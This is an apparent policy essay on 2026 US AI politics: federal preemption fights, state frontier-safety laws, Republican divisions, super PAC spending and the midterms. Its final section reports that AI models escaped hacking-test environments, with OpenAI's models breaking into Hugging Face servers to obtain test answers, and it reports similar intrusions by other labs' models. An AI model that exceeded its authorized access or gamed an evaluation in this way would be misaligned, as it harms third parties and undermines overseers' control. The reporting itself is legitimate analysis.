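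The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable, material risk that a model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a weapon, a serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. The commerce secretary could use the bill's emergency power only if such a harm looked imminent. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office says no other federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds. The bill would therefore limit the government as well as the companies, which may help explain why Republicans could support it.

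Narrower preemption won over some opponents. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticized the June draft, endorsed the bill, according to Capitol Releases. Another supporter, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, still wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* explained that state laws would lose force immediately, but a market of qualified verification organizations would take years to develop. ARI also objected that preemption no longer had an end date, that whistleblowers had no way to report violations, and that a developer could release a dangerous model if it judged the benefits greater than the risk.

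The timing objection is persuasive, because a law meant to reduce catastrophic risk could leave a period with fewer rules than before. Delaying preemption until the federal audits had begun would easily fix this.

By November the bill had 11 cosponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring. Then Democrats won control of Congress, and Trahan no longer needed to offer as much. On November 19 she released an outline that would make the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed, instead of a limit. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also require more incident reporting, along with audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not endorsed the changes by December 1.

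A federal floor could still lead to lawsuits, because it isn't always clear which of two laws is more protective. A state might require fewer audits than the federal law but more public disclosure. Unless Congress said how to compare the two laws, or who should do it, courts would have to decide.

Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a House vote in December, but by the end of November Trahan had still not released the full text of her rewrite. Butler, Utah legislator Doug Fiefia and tech lobbyist Matt Schruers debated preemption in Washington on December 1. Butler did not expect Congress to enact a comprehensive AI law within a year, and Fiefia was not confident that it could. Schruers expected some progress but was unsure how much (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

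### Which states have passed safety laws

So far, Democratic states have passed almost all the laws on frontier AI safety. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are closely related, and the federal draft draws heavily on them. Only Illinois requires outside audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Democrats controlled the legislature and the governor's office in all three states, and no Republican-controlled state appears to have enacted a comparable law.

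| State | Party in control | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| California | Democratic | Enacted a frontier safety law in 2025 |
| New York | Democratic | Enacted a frontier safety law in 2025 |
| Illinois | Democratic | Passed a frontier safety law with audits in 2026 |
| Connecticut | Democratic | Enacted a broad law on jobs, consumers and young people in 2026 |
| Colorado | Democratic | Replaced its AI discrimination law with a weaker one in 2026 |
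| Utah | Republican | A frontier safety bill died in the state Senate in 2026 |
| Texas | Republican | Banned certain deliberate misuses of AI in 2025 |
| Florida | Republican | The governor defended the state's right to regulate AI |

Democratic-controlled states passed all three laws, which suggests party sorting, but three is a small sample, and most Democratic-controlled states haven't passed one. Counting laws by party control also leaves out how the minority party voted. Connecticut's bill, for example, had support from both parties, although it was not mainly about frontier developers.

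Democratic governors have not always sided with regulation. Newsom vetoed a stricter California safety bill in 2024 before signing SB 53 a year later. But Connecticut's Ned Lamont signed his state's bill in 2026 even though the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, had asked him to veto it.

Utah is the most informative case, because Fiefia, a Republican and former technology sales manager, tried to pass a frontier safety law there and a Republican White House opposed him. His bill used the same 10²⁶ threshold as the FRONTIER Act. It would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to the state within 15 days, and it would have allowed whistleblowers to sue. Companies whose popular chatbots minors were likely to use would also have needed a child protection plan.

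A Utah AI bill cleared a state House committee without dissent. On February 12, 2026, the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill then died in the Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports.

In June, after the letter, Fiefia defeated a sitting state senator in the Republican primary by 69.5 percent to 30.5. Voters may have cared about other things, so one primary can't show that they rewarded him for the bill, but opposing the White House on AI evidently didn't end his political career. He plans to bring the bill back in the next session.

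Utah's experience suggests that Republican states lack frontier AI laws partly because the White House intervened. The bill might have failed anyway, but the first legislators to see it did not regard it as a Democratic idea. Its failure would be better evidence that state Republicans dislike such rules if the administration had stayed out.

Texas and Florida both regulate AI, which sets them apart from Trump's position on state laws, but neither has addressed the risk that a frontier model causes a catastrophe. Texas's law, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025, forbids people to build or use AI with the intent to encourage self-harm or unlawfully discriminate, among other things. A Republican legislator had first proposed something closer to Colorado's law and then narrowed it. In Florida, Governor Ron DeSantis's proposals have dealt mainly with matters such as children, consumers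 and data centers.

The November elections may widen the difference between Democratic and Republican states. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats gained full control of six more states and now hold 30 governorships. If several of those states pass frontier AI laws in 2027 and no Republican state does, the party split on state AI laws will look much more like the one on gun laws.

### The case for one national rule

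Supporters of a single rule point out that AI companies sell the same model in every state. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, and 131 became law. Schruers, its president, warns that states could define AI products differently. He also points to online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages while limiting the personal information they can collect to do it. A large company can pay lawyers to work through these differences and conflicts, but a small one might withdraw from a state.

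CCIA, a tech trade group that supports preemption, estimates that it would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this, more than nine tenths, is extra tax revenue, which depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how much faster businesses would adopt AI.

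The better argument for a national rule is that catastrophic risks cross state lines, which makes it hard to defend leaving them permanently to whichever states happen to act. If a model trained in California helped someone make a pathogen, people in Utah would be in as much danger as Californians, but they had no say in California's rules. A national regulator could also use classified information about threats, which state officials seldom see. Even Fiefia thinks the federal government should handle such catastrophic risks, while states deal with children's safety, deepfakes and fraud.

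The usual reply is that Congress has not acted and states cannot be expected to wait. In June 2026, 203 legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze in Obernolte and Trahan's draft. They predicted that technology companies would use the freeze in court against other state laws. Butler said in December 2025 that there was no evidence that companies could not comply with the state laws already in force. He wants Congress to match the strongest state protections nationally. Courts could then resolve any direct conflicts between federal and state law.

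The patchwork argument is also weaker for frontier safety than for AI in general. The 131 laws that CCIA counted cover many subjects. Only three states have comprehensive frontier safety laws, and those laws are similar. They apply to a handful of very rich companies, so the burden on small businesses is a poor reason to override them. Uniformity would matter more if a dozen states passed conflicting audit rules.

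A national law with strong duties could justify barring states from setting stricter rules, particularly if states could help enforce it and the bar expired after a few years. The moratorium would have blocked state laws without imposing any duties in their place. The White House framework offered some protections but no mandatory safety rules for frontier developers. If the administration had objected only to the patchwork of state laws, the June draft would have given it much of what it wanted, yet the White House bargained with Blackburn over children and artists instead. The administration seems to object to binding duties on developers as well as to having different ones in each state.

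### Parties against each other, or Washington against the states?

Republicans are divided over preemption, mostly between national leaders and state officials. Trump, Cruz and Scalise wanted to override state laws, while governors, legislators and a few members of Congress resisted. Public opinion has not settled the dispute, since few voters in either party told Annenberg that the states should lead. Democrats have mostly opposed broad preemption, but they disagreed over Trahan's narrower version. No recorded vote in Congress on preemption alone has yet set most Republicans against most Democrats.

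State action on frontier safety rules looks more partisan than the fight over preemption. This pattern would be stronger evidence that the parties are dividing over AI safety if Republican legislatures had considered and rejected such rules on their own, but the White House intervened in Utah.

The alliance that defeated the moratorium may not survive into the new Congress, because it included both people who wanted AI regulation and people who wanted Washington to leave their states alone. Trahan's floor would satisfy California by leaving stricter state laws in place, but it would also impose federal duties on developers in Texas and Florida, whether or not those states wanted them. A Republican governor who opposed the moratorium in 2025 as federal interference could oppose the floor in 2027 for the same reason. Opposition to the moratorium therefore doesn't mean that the 99 senators,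 or the governors who supported them, are likely to support a federal safety law.

The meaning of a split between Trahan and Obernolte would also depend on its cause. In July, three House Republicans signed on to a bill with mandatory audits, incident reports and emergency powers. If they abandon it only because it no longer overrides stricter state laws, the parties will be fighting over who regulates AI, and a compromise such as a temporary ceiling on state rules might win those Republicans back. If they stop supporting the audits and reports themselves, that would be a much clearer sign that safety is becoming a party issue.

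## Conservative critics, campaign money and the 2026 elections

Republicans disagree about whether Washington or the states should regulate AI, and also about whether the AI industry is good for their voters. The industry's critics include Senator Josh Hawley, Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, and religious and family groups. Its allies include Trump, his former AI adviser David Sacks and the investor Marc Andreessen. If the critics can change how Republicans vote, AI safety is unlikely to divide the parties as gun control has. The party's heavy losses in November 2026 gave the critics an unusually good opportunity.

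### Why some conservatives distrust the industry

The conservatives Semafor described in November 2025 worried about lost jobs, the decline of reading and chatbots that make lonely men lonelier. Most of the critics' reasons, like these, have little to do with catastrophic accidents. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies said Trump should listen to the child-safety movement, religious Americans and workers.

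These worries call for different remedies. A tax on automation might satisfy someone who fears losing a job, and age checks might satisfy a parent. Neither would do much to satisfy someone who thinks replacing a friend with a chatbot degrades human dignity.

Concentrated power bothers conservatives too. Toscano blamed Sacks for Trump's AI policy and called Sacks's interests, as a representative of Big Tech, "fundamentally misaligned with the base". Many on the right also remember that social media companies banned Trump. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI* (2026), Joel Thayer, who runs a technology policy group, sees a precedent in antitrust. Both parties decided that a few technology companies had too much power, but conservatives mostly complained about censorship and liberals about monopoly.

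Hawley's concerns are closer to AI safety than those of most of the others. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, he opened an investigation and asked at a hearing who is liable "when AI goes rogue", according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). But he also spends much of his effort on electricity costs. In February he and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill to make data centers supply their own power.

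### What the industry's allies say

The allies' main argument is about China. Josh Vlasto, a former Democratic aide who speaks for the industry's largest political group, told Semafor that AI could create jobs and improve health care and education, and asked whether people would rather the United States or China controlled it. Their next argument is about growth, with Sacks warning that a reversal on AI investment could cause a recession.

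Some conservatives dislike regulation in general. Townhall's *Republican Senator Josh Hawley Has Called for a Nationwide Data Center Moratorium* (2026) accuses Hawley's side of trading long-term prosperity for votes. It calls claims about data centers and utility bills "overblown", blames politicians for failing to modernize the electrical grid, and argues that past regulation protected the dominant companies that populists now attack.

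These arguments are much stronger against some proposals than others. A national halt to data center construction could slow growth and help China. A duty to report accidents would take almost no money or computing power from a frontier developer, so critics have to argue that small rules lead to big ones.

Many Republicans fit neither camp. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) describes lawmakers who trust the technology, distrust the largest companies that build it, and dismiss warnings of disaster as a way for those companies to make money. Dislike of Big Tech can therefore weaken support for AI safety, because several of the best-known warnings come from the heads of AI companies.

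### How far Hawley and Sanders agree

On November 11, Hawley listed a moratorium on data centers among the things Senate Republicans should do before they lost their majority. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, had already introduced a bill for one. Hawley and Sanders therefore agree on data centers, the AI issue that currently angers voters most.

Hawley and Sanders agree on little else. In his post, Hawley also called for defunding Planned Parenthood and suspending the gas tax. Sanders has proposed public ownership of half of every American AI company and a $1,000 dividend for each citizen, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*. On safety, Hawley mostly wants people to be able to sue developers, while Sanders wants a new federal department and a ban on superintelligence.

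Few Republican senators seem ready to back even the national moratorium. Roger Marshall of Kansas said in July that he would "certainly support" local moratoriums. Jon Husted of Ohio wanted companies to pay for their own power. The economist Matt Hasan told Newsweek that a coalition demanding accountability is not the same as one prepared to stop construction nationally.

A moratorium would also be a poor substitute for a safety law. It might slow the training of frontier models by limiting computing power, but it would not require anyone to audit the models, and companies could build data centers elsewhere. Google has already announced a $15 billion expansion of its data centers in Malaysia.

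### Do the critics change votes or only talk?

In September 2026, after Trump called fears about AI a hoax, more than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW that they took the risks seriously (Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026)). That was a rare break with the president, but it was less politically risky than a vote would have been. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reported that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders the same week to hold a vote on their AI bill. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as elusive while Trump opposed regulation.

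The critics have had more success blocking legislation than passing it. In 2025 they helped defeat the moratorium on state AI laws, when four Republican defections would have been enough to defeat it in the Senate. Passing a safety law over Trump's veto would require many more Republicans to oppose him publicly and agree on the same text.

Republican voters showed a similar gap between opinion and action in November. Most told exit pollsters that they opposed a new data center in their area, yet they voted overwhelmingly Republican, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*. A Republican senator could reasonably conclude that most of these voters will complain about AI and stay loyal, but a party can lose a close race even if only a few of its voters leave.

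### The campaign groups and their money

The fight over AI also produced two rival networks of super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Leading the Future wants light federal rules instead of a patchwork of state ones. Public First wants stricter safeguards. Its leaders are Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, and Brad Carson, the former Democratic congressman who also runs ARI. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives both networks' totals shortly after the election.

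| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main donors | Andreessen, his partner Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife | Anthropic |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected by the first count | 41 | 10 |

Leading the Future copied its method from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. According to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*, from HR NEWS, the method is to raise a very large sum, use it to punish candidates who favor regulation, and spread money among friends in both parties. Vlasto has been a spokesman for both Leading the Future and Fairshake. The AI network also has separate committees for Democrats (Think Big) and Republicans (American Mission), plus a nonprofit that can run issue advertisements without naming its donors.

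Fairshake spent $166 million in the 2026 elections, about three times as much as Leading the Future, and it had an easier job. Few Americans own cryptocurrency, as Semafor points out, so a candidate who pleased the industry was unlikely to lose other voters' support. But voters had strong feelings about data centers and chatbots, so accepting the AI industry's help could lose a candidate votes.

The published totals don't show how much each network spent on each party. Individual sums suggest that Leading the Future spent millions on both. Its largest known expense was $8 million to oppose a candidate in a Democratic primary, and it spent over $1 million to help Melissa Bean win a different Democratic primary, in Illinois. It spent $1.4 million on four Republican House candidates in Texas, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early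 wins*. It also spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, a Republican who was elected governor of Florida.

The donors' other giving was far more one-sided. Andreessen and Horowitz contributed $116 million over the election cycle, mainly to Republicans, and the Brockmans gave $50 million, mostly to Republican campaigns, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*. They also report that Elon Musk spent roughly $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas. Donors give for many reasons besides AI, but a voter had good grounds to see the AI industry as a Republican ally, even though the industry's own super PACs supported both parties.

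### What the money won

Leading the Future's success rate is misleading because most of its candidates were in safe seats. An Intercept analysis cited by HR NEWS found that only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October. Leading the Future also backed Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith of Mississippi, who lost one of the races still undecided at the first count.

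The closer contests are more informative. The amounts below come mainly from Miller and colleagues and from UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

| Contest | Spending by AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York House primary | $8 million against Alex Bores (Democrat), $15 million for him | Lost |
| North Carolina House primary | Over $1.6 million for Valerie Foushee (Democrat) | Won |
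| South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Lost |
| Montana House | Over $500,000 for Aaron Flint (Republican), over $1 million against him | Lost |
| North Carolina House | Over $500,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) | Lost |
| California House | Over $1 million against Jimmy Gomez (Democrat) | Lost |

The money spent against Gomez and Flint came from Guardrails Alliance, a group founded in June to counter the industry's super PACs. Gomez lost to Angela Gonzalez-Torres, whom the group also supported.

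Bores wrote New York's frontier safety law, the RAISE Act, and Leading the Future made him its first target. The attack helped him at first by bringing him attention when he was not a frontrunner. He then lost the June primary, and both critics and supporters of the industry treated his defeat as proof of its power. But Public First spent nearly twice as much for him as Leading the Future spent against him, so money alone cannot explain the result.

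His defeat also cost Leading the Future funding. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million to the network. Ron Conway, its only named Democratic funder, said in October that he would not give again.

Public First also had a problem, and it matters more for whether the parties divide. The group tried to elect safety advocates in both parties but mostly added Democrats to Congress. It did well with Democrats such as Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, who both wrote state AI laws. Several Republicans it supported lost, though Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah won. The imbalance probably reflects a bad year for Republicans more than their voters' views on safety rules.

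### Does either side resemble the NRA?

Neither network has active members like the NRA's. Leading the Future depends on a few rich donors, and it lost one donation worth nearly half of what it spent on the midterms. Public First depends heavily on Anthropic, which had supplied half of its $80 million by the time Scripps News published *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

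A group with money but no members also wins little loyalty from the candidates it supports. Donalds endorsed state AI rules that Leading the Future's funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails and said AI "could also destroy our kids".

Still, the industry doesn't need members to block a bill, because money that gets it access to a few lawmakers can help stop or weaken the bill. After the election, Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, reminded supporters of regulation that they need 60 votes in the Senate.

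Residents who fight data centers may be the closest equivalent to the NRA's membership. They know one another, attend meetings and vote on the issue. But many would probably stop once a project was canceled, while gun owners have a reason to stay involved for life. A new group called Irreplaceable wants to build a lasting movement for a halt to frontier AI. In early December it began a campaign costing at least $1 million, modeled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, AP reports. The group is too new to have shown that it can change an election.

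### The November results and the ballot measures

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3. NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) reported the next morning, based on the Associated Press's race calls, that they had taken seven Senate seats from Republicans, in North Carolina, South Carolina, Ohio, Texas, Kansas, Iowa and Maine. They later won Mississippi and Alaska. American Journal News, which favors the Democrats, reported in *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* that they had also flipped 44 House seats by November 19.

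Voters also passed more than 40 local measures to restrict data centers, by Crowell & Moring's count. The election site Ballotpedia and CNBC counted slightly fewer, with 40 of 41 measures passing in ten states. The only defeat was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews of industrial projects. The measures ranged from outright bans to limits on energy use and advisory votes, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*.

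The measures are good evidence that opposition to data centers can win a local election. They are weaker evidence about the country as a whole, because 21 of those that passed were in Ohio, and people usually put a measure on the ballot where they are already angry. None of the measures regulated frontier models.

### What the exit poll can and cannot show

In NBC's exit poll, 23 percent of voters called AI and data centers crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a major factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). Together, these groups made up 65 percent of Democrats and 39 percent of Republicans. The 26-point gap measures how much the issue mattered to voters, not which policies they wanted. A Republican who wanted the US to beat China on AI and a Democrat who wanted to ban superintelligence could both have called AI crucial.

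Voters could also call several issues crucial, and AI ranked below others such as the cost of living and corruption. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favors light regulation, cites an October poll by The New York Times and Siena in which under 1 percent named AI and data centers as the most important issue in their vote. Gallup found that AI and data centers ranked tenth of 11 issues, ahead of only climate change.

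Because the exit poll asked about AI and data centers together, it can't separate safety from electricity bills, but another survey gives some idea of the mix. Researchers asked 1,000 adults in August about data centers in their communities and let them explain their views in their own words. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* gives the results:

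| Concern | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| The environment | 28% |
| Quality of life, including noise | 15% |
| General distrust of AI and the industry | 13% |
| Higher utility costs | 10% |

Only about one in eight mentioned AI itself, and they included both people who distrusted the companies and people who feared the technology. But people can object to a data center for other reasons and still fear AI. In the NBC poll, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and CBS News found that people who held that view were more likely to oppose local data centers.

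The researchers also found that opponents of data centers were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after accounting for party, ideology and demographics. This is the best evidence here that the issue helped Democrats, but the causation could be reversed. Someone who had turned against Republicans over prices might have started listening to Democratic candidates and then adopted their view of data centers, as Lenz's research would predict.

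Individual races don't settle the matter either. Graham lost in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points, after the AI industry spent millions on her. But Democrats also gained seats in many other states, and NPR says living costs and corruption dominated the campaign. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott froze new data center connections to the electricity grid in August but still lost to Gina Hinojosa. Voters may not have believed his change of position, or other issues may have decided the race.

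Researchers could design a better survey by asking about AI safety, data centers and electricity prices separately, and by questioning the same people before and after the campaign. They could also compare similar districts where only some of the candidates campaigned against data centers.

### Have the losses changed Republicans?

In October the technology consultant Evan Swarztrauber predicted that a Democratic wave large enough to flip the Senate could push Republicans toward tougher AI bills, such as Hawley's liability bill and the FRONTIER Act. He thought a narrow loss of the House would let Republicans claim vindication. The wave came, so his prediction can be compared with what Republicans did in the following month.

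Many strategists and activists changed their tone, or at least felt freer to criticize the industry. *الولايات المتحدة تنقلب على أباطرة وادي السيليكون*, an Arabic article by Miller and Morris on the break with Silicon Valley, quotes the Republican strategist Brendan Steinhauser, who wants the party to send technology executives back to California and distance itself from Musk and Sacks. Amy Kremer, a pro-Trump activist, said Republicans had gambled on AI money and ignored their voters. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, told Miller and colleagues that the message of beating China "did not resonate at all in places that it really needed to".

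Sean Spicer, Trump's former press secretary, may have made the most useful proposal. In *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026*, Spicer (2026) calls for Congress to write Trump's September accord into law. The accord asks companies to use internal and external auditors, and a law could turn that voluntary promise into a legal duty. Republicans could also present the law as Trump's policy, which would make it easier for their voters to accept.

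Elected officials have changed less:

| Republicans | Before the election | In the month after it |
|---|---|---|
| Trump | Opposed binding rules | Said he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", his name for AI |
| Hawley | Sponsored bills on liability and power costs | Called for a national data center moratorium |
| Obernolte | Wrote the FRONTIER Act with Trahan | Had not endorsed her tougher version |
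| Maloy | Sponsored a bill on AI and nuclear risks | Outlined new legislation with two Democrats |

Hawley and Maloy did more than before, but both had already supported AI legislation. Stronger evidence for Swarztrauber's prediction would be a Republican who opposed tough AI rules in October and sponsored them in November, but no clear example has emerged. Some of the eight Republicans in the new AI safety caucus may be recent converts. AP also reports that some Republicans have joined Democrats in proposing to slow AI development, but it does not name them.

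The Senate's 73–25 vote to advance the energy bill with protections against data center costs is less encouraging than it looks. Nearly all Republicans who voted supported it, and at least 21 of the 25 opponents were Democrats (Greenwood 2026, *Senators who voted against data centers paying own energy bills*). But Republicans already wanted the bill's faster permits, and environmental groups say it would open public land to data centers. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, later accused Republicans of blocking a vote on his amendment to prevent that (Common Dreams, *Wyden Denounces Senate GOP for Blocking Effort to Ban Data Centers*).

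Republican support for cost protections was not new either. In September, Senate Democrats had blocked a Republican bill on data center power costs because they thought it was too weak, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*. The bill, which Trump had said he would sign, would have required state regulators to consider cost-sharing standards but not to adopt them. Republicans were thus already responding to anger about electricity costs before they lost, but their response left frontier developers alone.

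A month is too little time to reject the prediction, especially since Republican leaders still controlled what came to a vote. The incentives are also mixed. Blair Levin, a former telecommunications official who spoke at the same event as Swarztrauber, expects the AI market to crash eventually and thinks voters could blame whichever party had passed a law beforehand. Republicans might therefore prefer to let Democrats act alone, particularly as Trump promises to become "Mr. Veto".

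Levin sees a bigger opening in the 2028 presidential race. He said before the midterms that if Democrats won by a large margin, DeSantis or Hawley could run against Vice President JD Vance for the Republican nomination on an anti-AI platform. Republican voters could then choose between two positions on AI without having to support a Democrat. Such a primary would test the critics' strength much better than the midterms, provided the candidates argued about safety rules as well as data centers.

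## What the AI incidents of 2026 changed

Members of both parties saw new evidence of AI's dangers well before the November election. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each admitted in 2026 that their models had broken into other organizations' computers during tests. Congress had passed no law in response by early December. This fits the claim that party loyalty keeps disasters from changing policy, but there are other possible explanations. The incidents are also only a partial test of that claim, because none is known to have killed or injured anyone.

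### What happened

The most serious incident took place in July, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to find the answers to the test. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and also broke into OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on July 21 and called the incident unprecedented. In late August the company admitted it had missed several warnings. Staff had looked into an alert on June 27 and decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

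Anthropic then checked the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on July 30, 2026, reported that the company's models had broken into three organizations since April. In the worst case, a model reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data.

Meta said on August 5 that one of its models had hacked another company during testing (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test in May, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2026).

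AI agents also targeted an Australian government website containing health information, and there were reports of attempts to hack the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), by the law firm Dickinson Wright, lists these cases.

### What officials did

| Date (2026) | Response | Who | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 23 | AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (Democrat), Moran (Republican) | Bill |
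| August 7 | Letter on the Meta incident | Blunt Rochester (Democrat) | Statement |
| Late August | Subpoena to OpenAI | Alabama attorney general (Republican) | Inquiry |
| September | Senate investigation of OpenAI | Hawley (Republican) | Inquiry |
| Mid-September | Posts dismissing warnings about AI | Trump | Statement |
| September 29 | White House accord | Trump and six executives | Voluntary promise |
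| October 1 | AI Agent Accountability Act | Hawley (Republican), Murphy (Democrat) | Bill |
| October 7 | CLAIM Act | Trahan (Democrat) | Draft bill |
| October 7 | Framework on catastrophic risks | Cantwell (Democrat) | Proposal |
| November 4–5 | Calls for a pause in advanced AI development | Ansari and Casar (Democrats) | Statement |
| November 6 | "100% in favor of Super Intelligence" | Trump | Statement |

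None of these responses created a new federal duty for AI developers. The inquiries have some legal force because a court can enforce a subpoena. They can uncover facts or lead to a lawsuit under existing law, but they cannot make every developer submit to audits. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was also investigating AI companies, but the incidents did not prompt that inquiry. Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that it started before OpenAI disclosed the attack.

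The Justice Department also set up a task force on crimes involving advanced AI. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump vows to back US states looking to build AI-driven wealth*, its priorities are foreign adversaries and people or organizations that misuse AI. Those priorities may not cover a developer whose model escapes from a test.

The White House accord is a promise signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, and it relies largely on measures such as internal and external safety audits. Trump called it "morally binding". Senator Richard Blumenthal answered that companies could simply stop being "morally bound" (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). Outside audits could still reduce risk if the companies keep their word. But a company that is losing ground to a rival has the most reason to skip an audit,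 and the accord has no penalty for skipping one.

The companies changed their practices faster than Congress changed the law. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on July 23, the day its review found the first suspicious records. OpenAI paused some of its work and delayed the release of its Astra model.

### What the new bills would have done about Hugging Face

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure, so they had probably written much of it beforehand. Moran is the Republican co-chair of the House AI safety caucus, so the bill is bipartisan. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, require companies to report serious incidents within 15 days, and fine them up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

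Yet the bill might not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing and only systems that a company offers to others. The attack began during a test, and OpenAI had not released the model that did most of the damage. All the incidents that Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed also happened during tests, so the bill could become law and still not cover the kind of accident that worried people that summer.

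The AI Agent Accountability Act would come closer. It would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, to companies that build or run AI agents. Developers could face civil and criminal liability for failing to take reasonable precautions if they knew, or had reason to know, that their agents could hack, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. The alerts OpenAI missed would be useful evidence. Anthropic's liability would be harder to establish, since its models got out through a connection that it and its testing partner had left open by mistake. A court would have to decide whether a reasonable developer would have checked the connection.

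Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, a draft bill that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). On the same day, Senator Maria Cantwell published a framework for dealing with "catastrophic" risks (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Her framework would require developers to report promptly when they lose control of an agent or a critical safeguard fails, according to Crowell & Moring.

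Liability and reporting rules work mainly after something has gone wrong, although the threat of a lawsuit can make a company more careful beforehand. The FRONTIER Act would do more to prevent accidents, but Trahan and Obernolte published their first draft almost seven weeks before OpenAI's disclosure. The attack gave them a new argument for the bill.

### Did the parties draw opposite lessons?

Trump did the most to turn the warnings into a party issue. In September, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to slow down, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The post, quoted in The Daily Beast's *Trump Launches Jaw-Dropping AI Conspiracy Theory Self-Own*, also described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers.

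In other posts that week, he wrote that the people who said AI would destroy the world and that data centers were harming nearby neighborhoods had also said climate change would wipe out the world. He called them radical leftists, according to Infostart's Hungarian report *Donald Trump szerint nem veszélyes a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026). He also accused liberals of wanting to destroy AI, according to the Lithuanian newspaper Kauno diena's article *Trumpas*.

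These posts are strong party cues because they tie a new issue to one on which most Republicans already know their side. But they describe the critics inaccurately. The warning that set off the argument came from the head of an AI company. Most Republicans also opposed new data centers in their own area, so some of the people Trump called radical leftists had probably voted for him.

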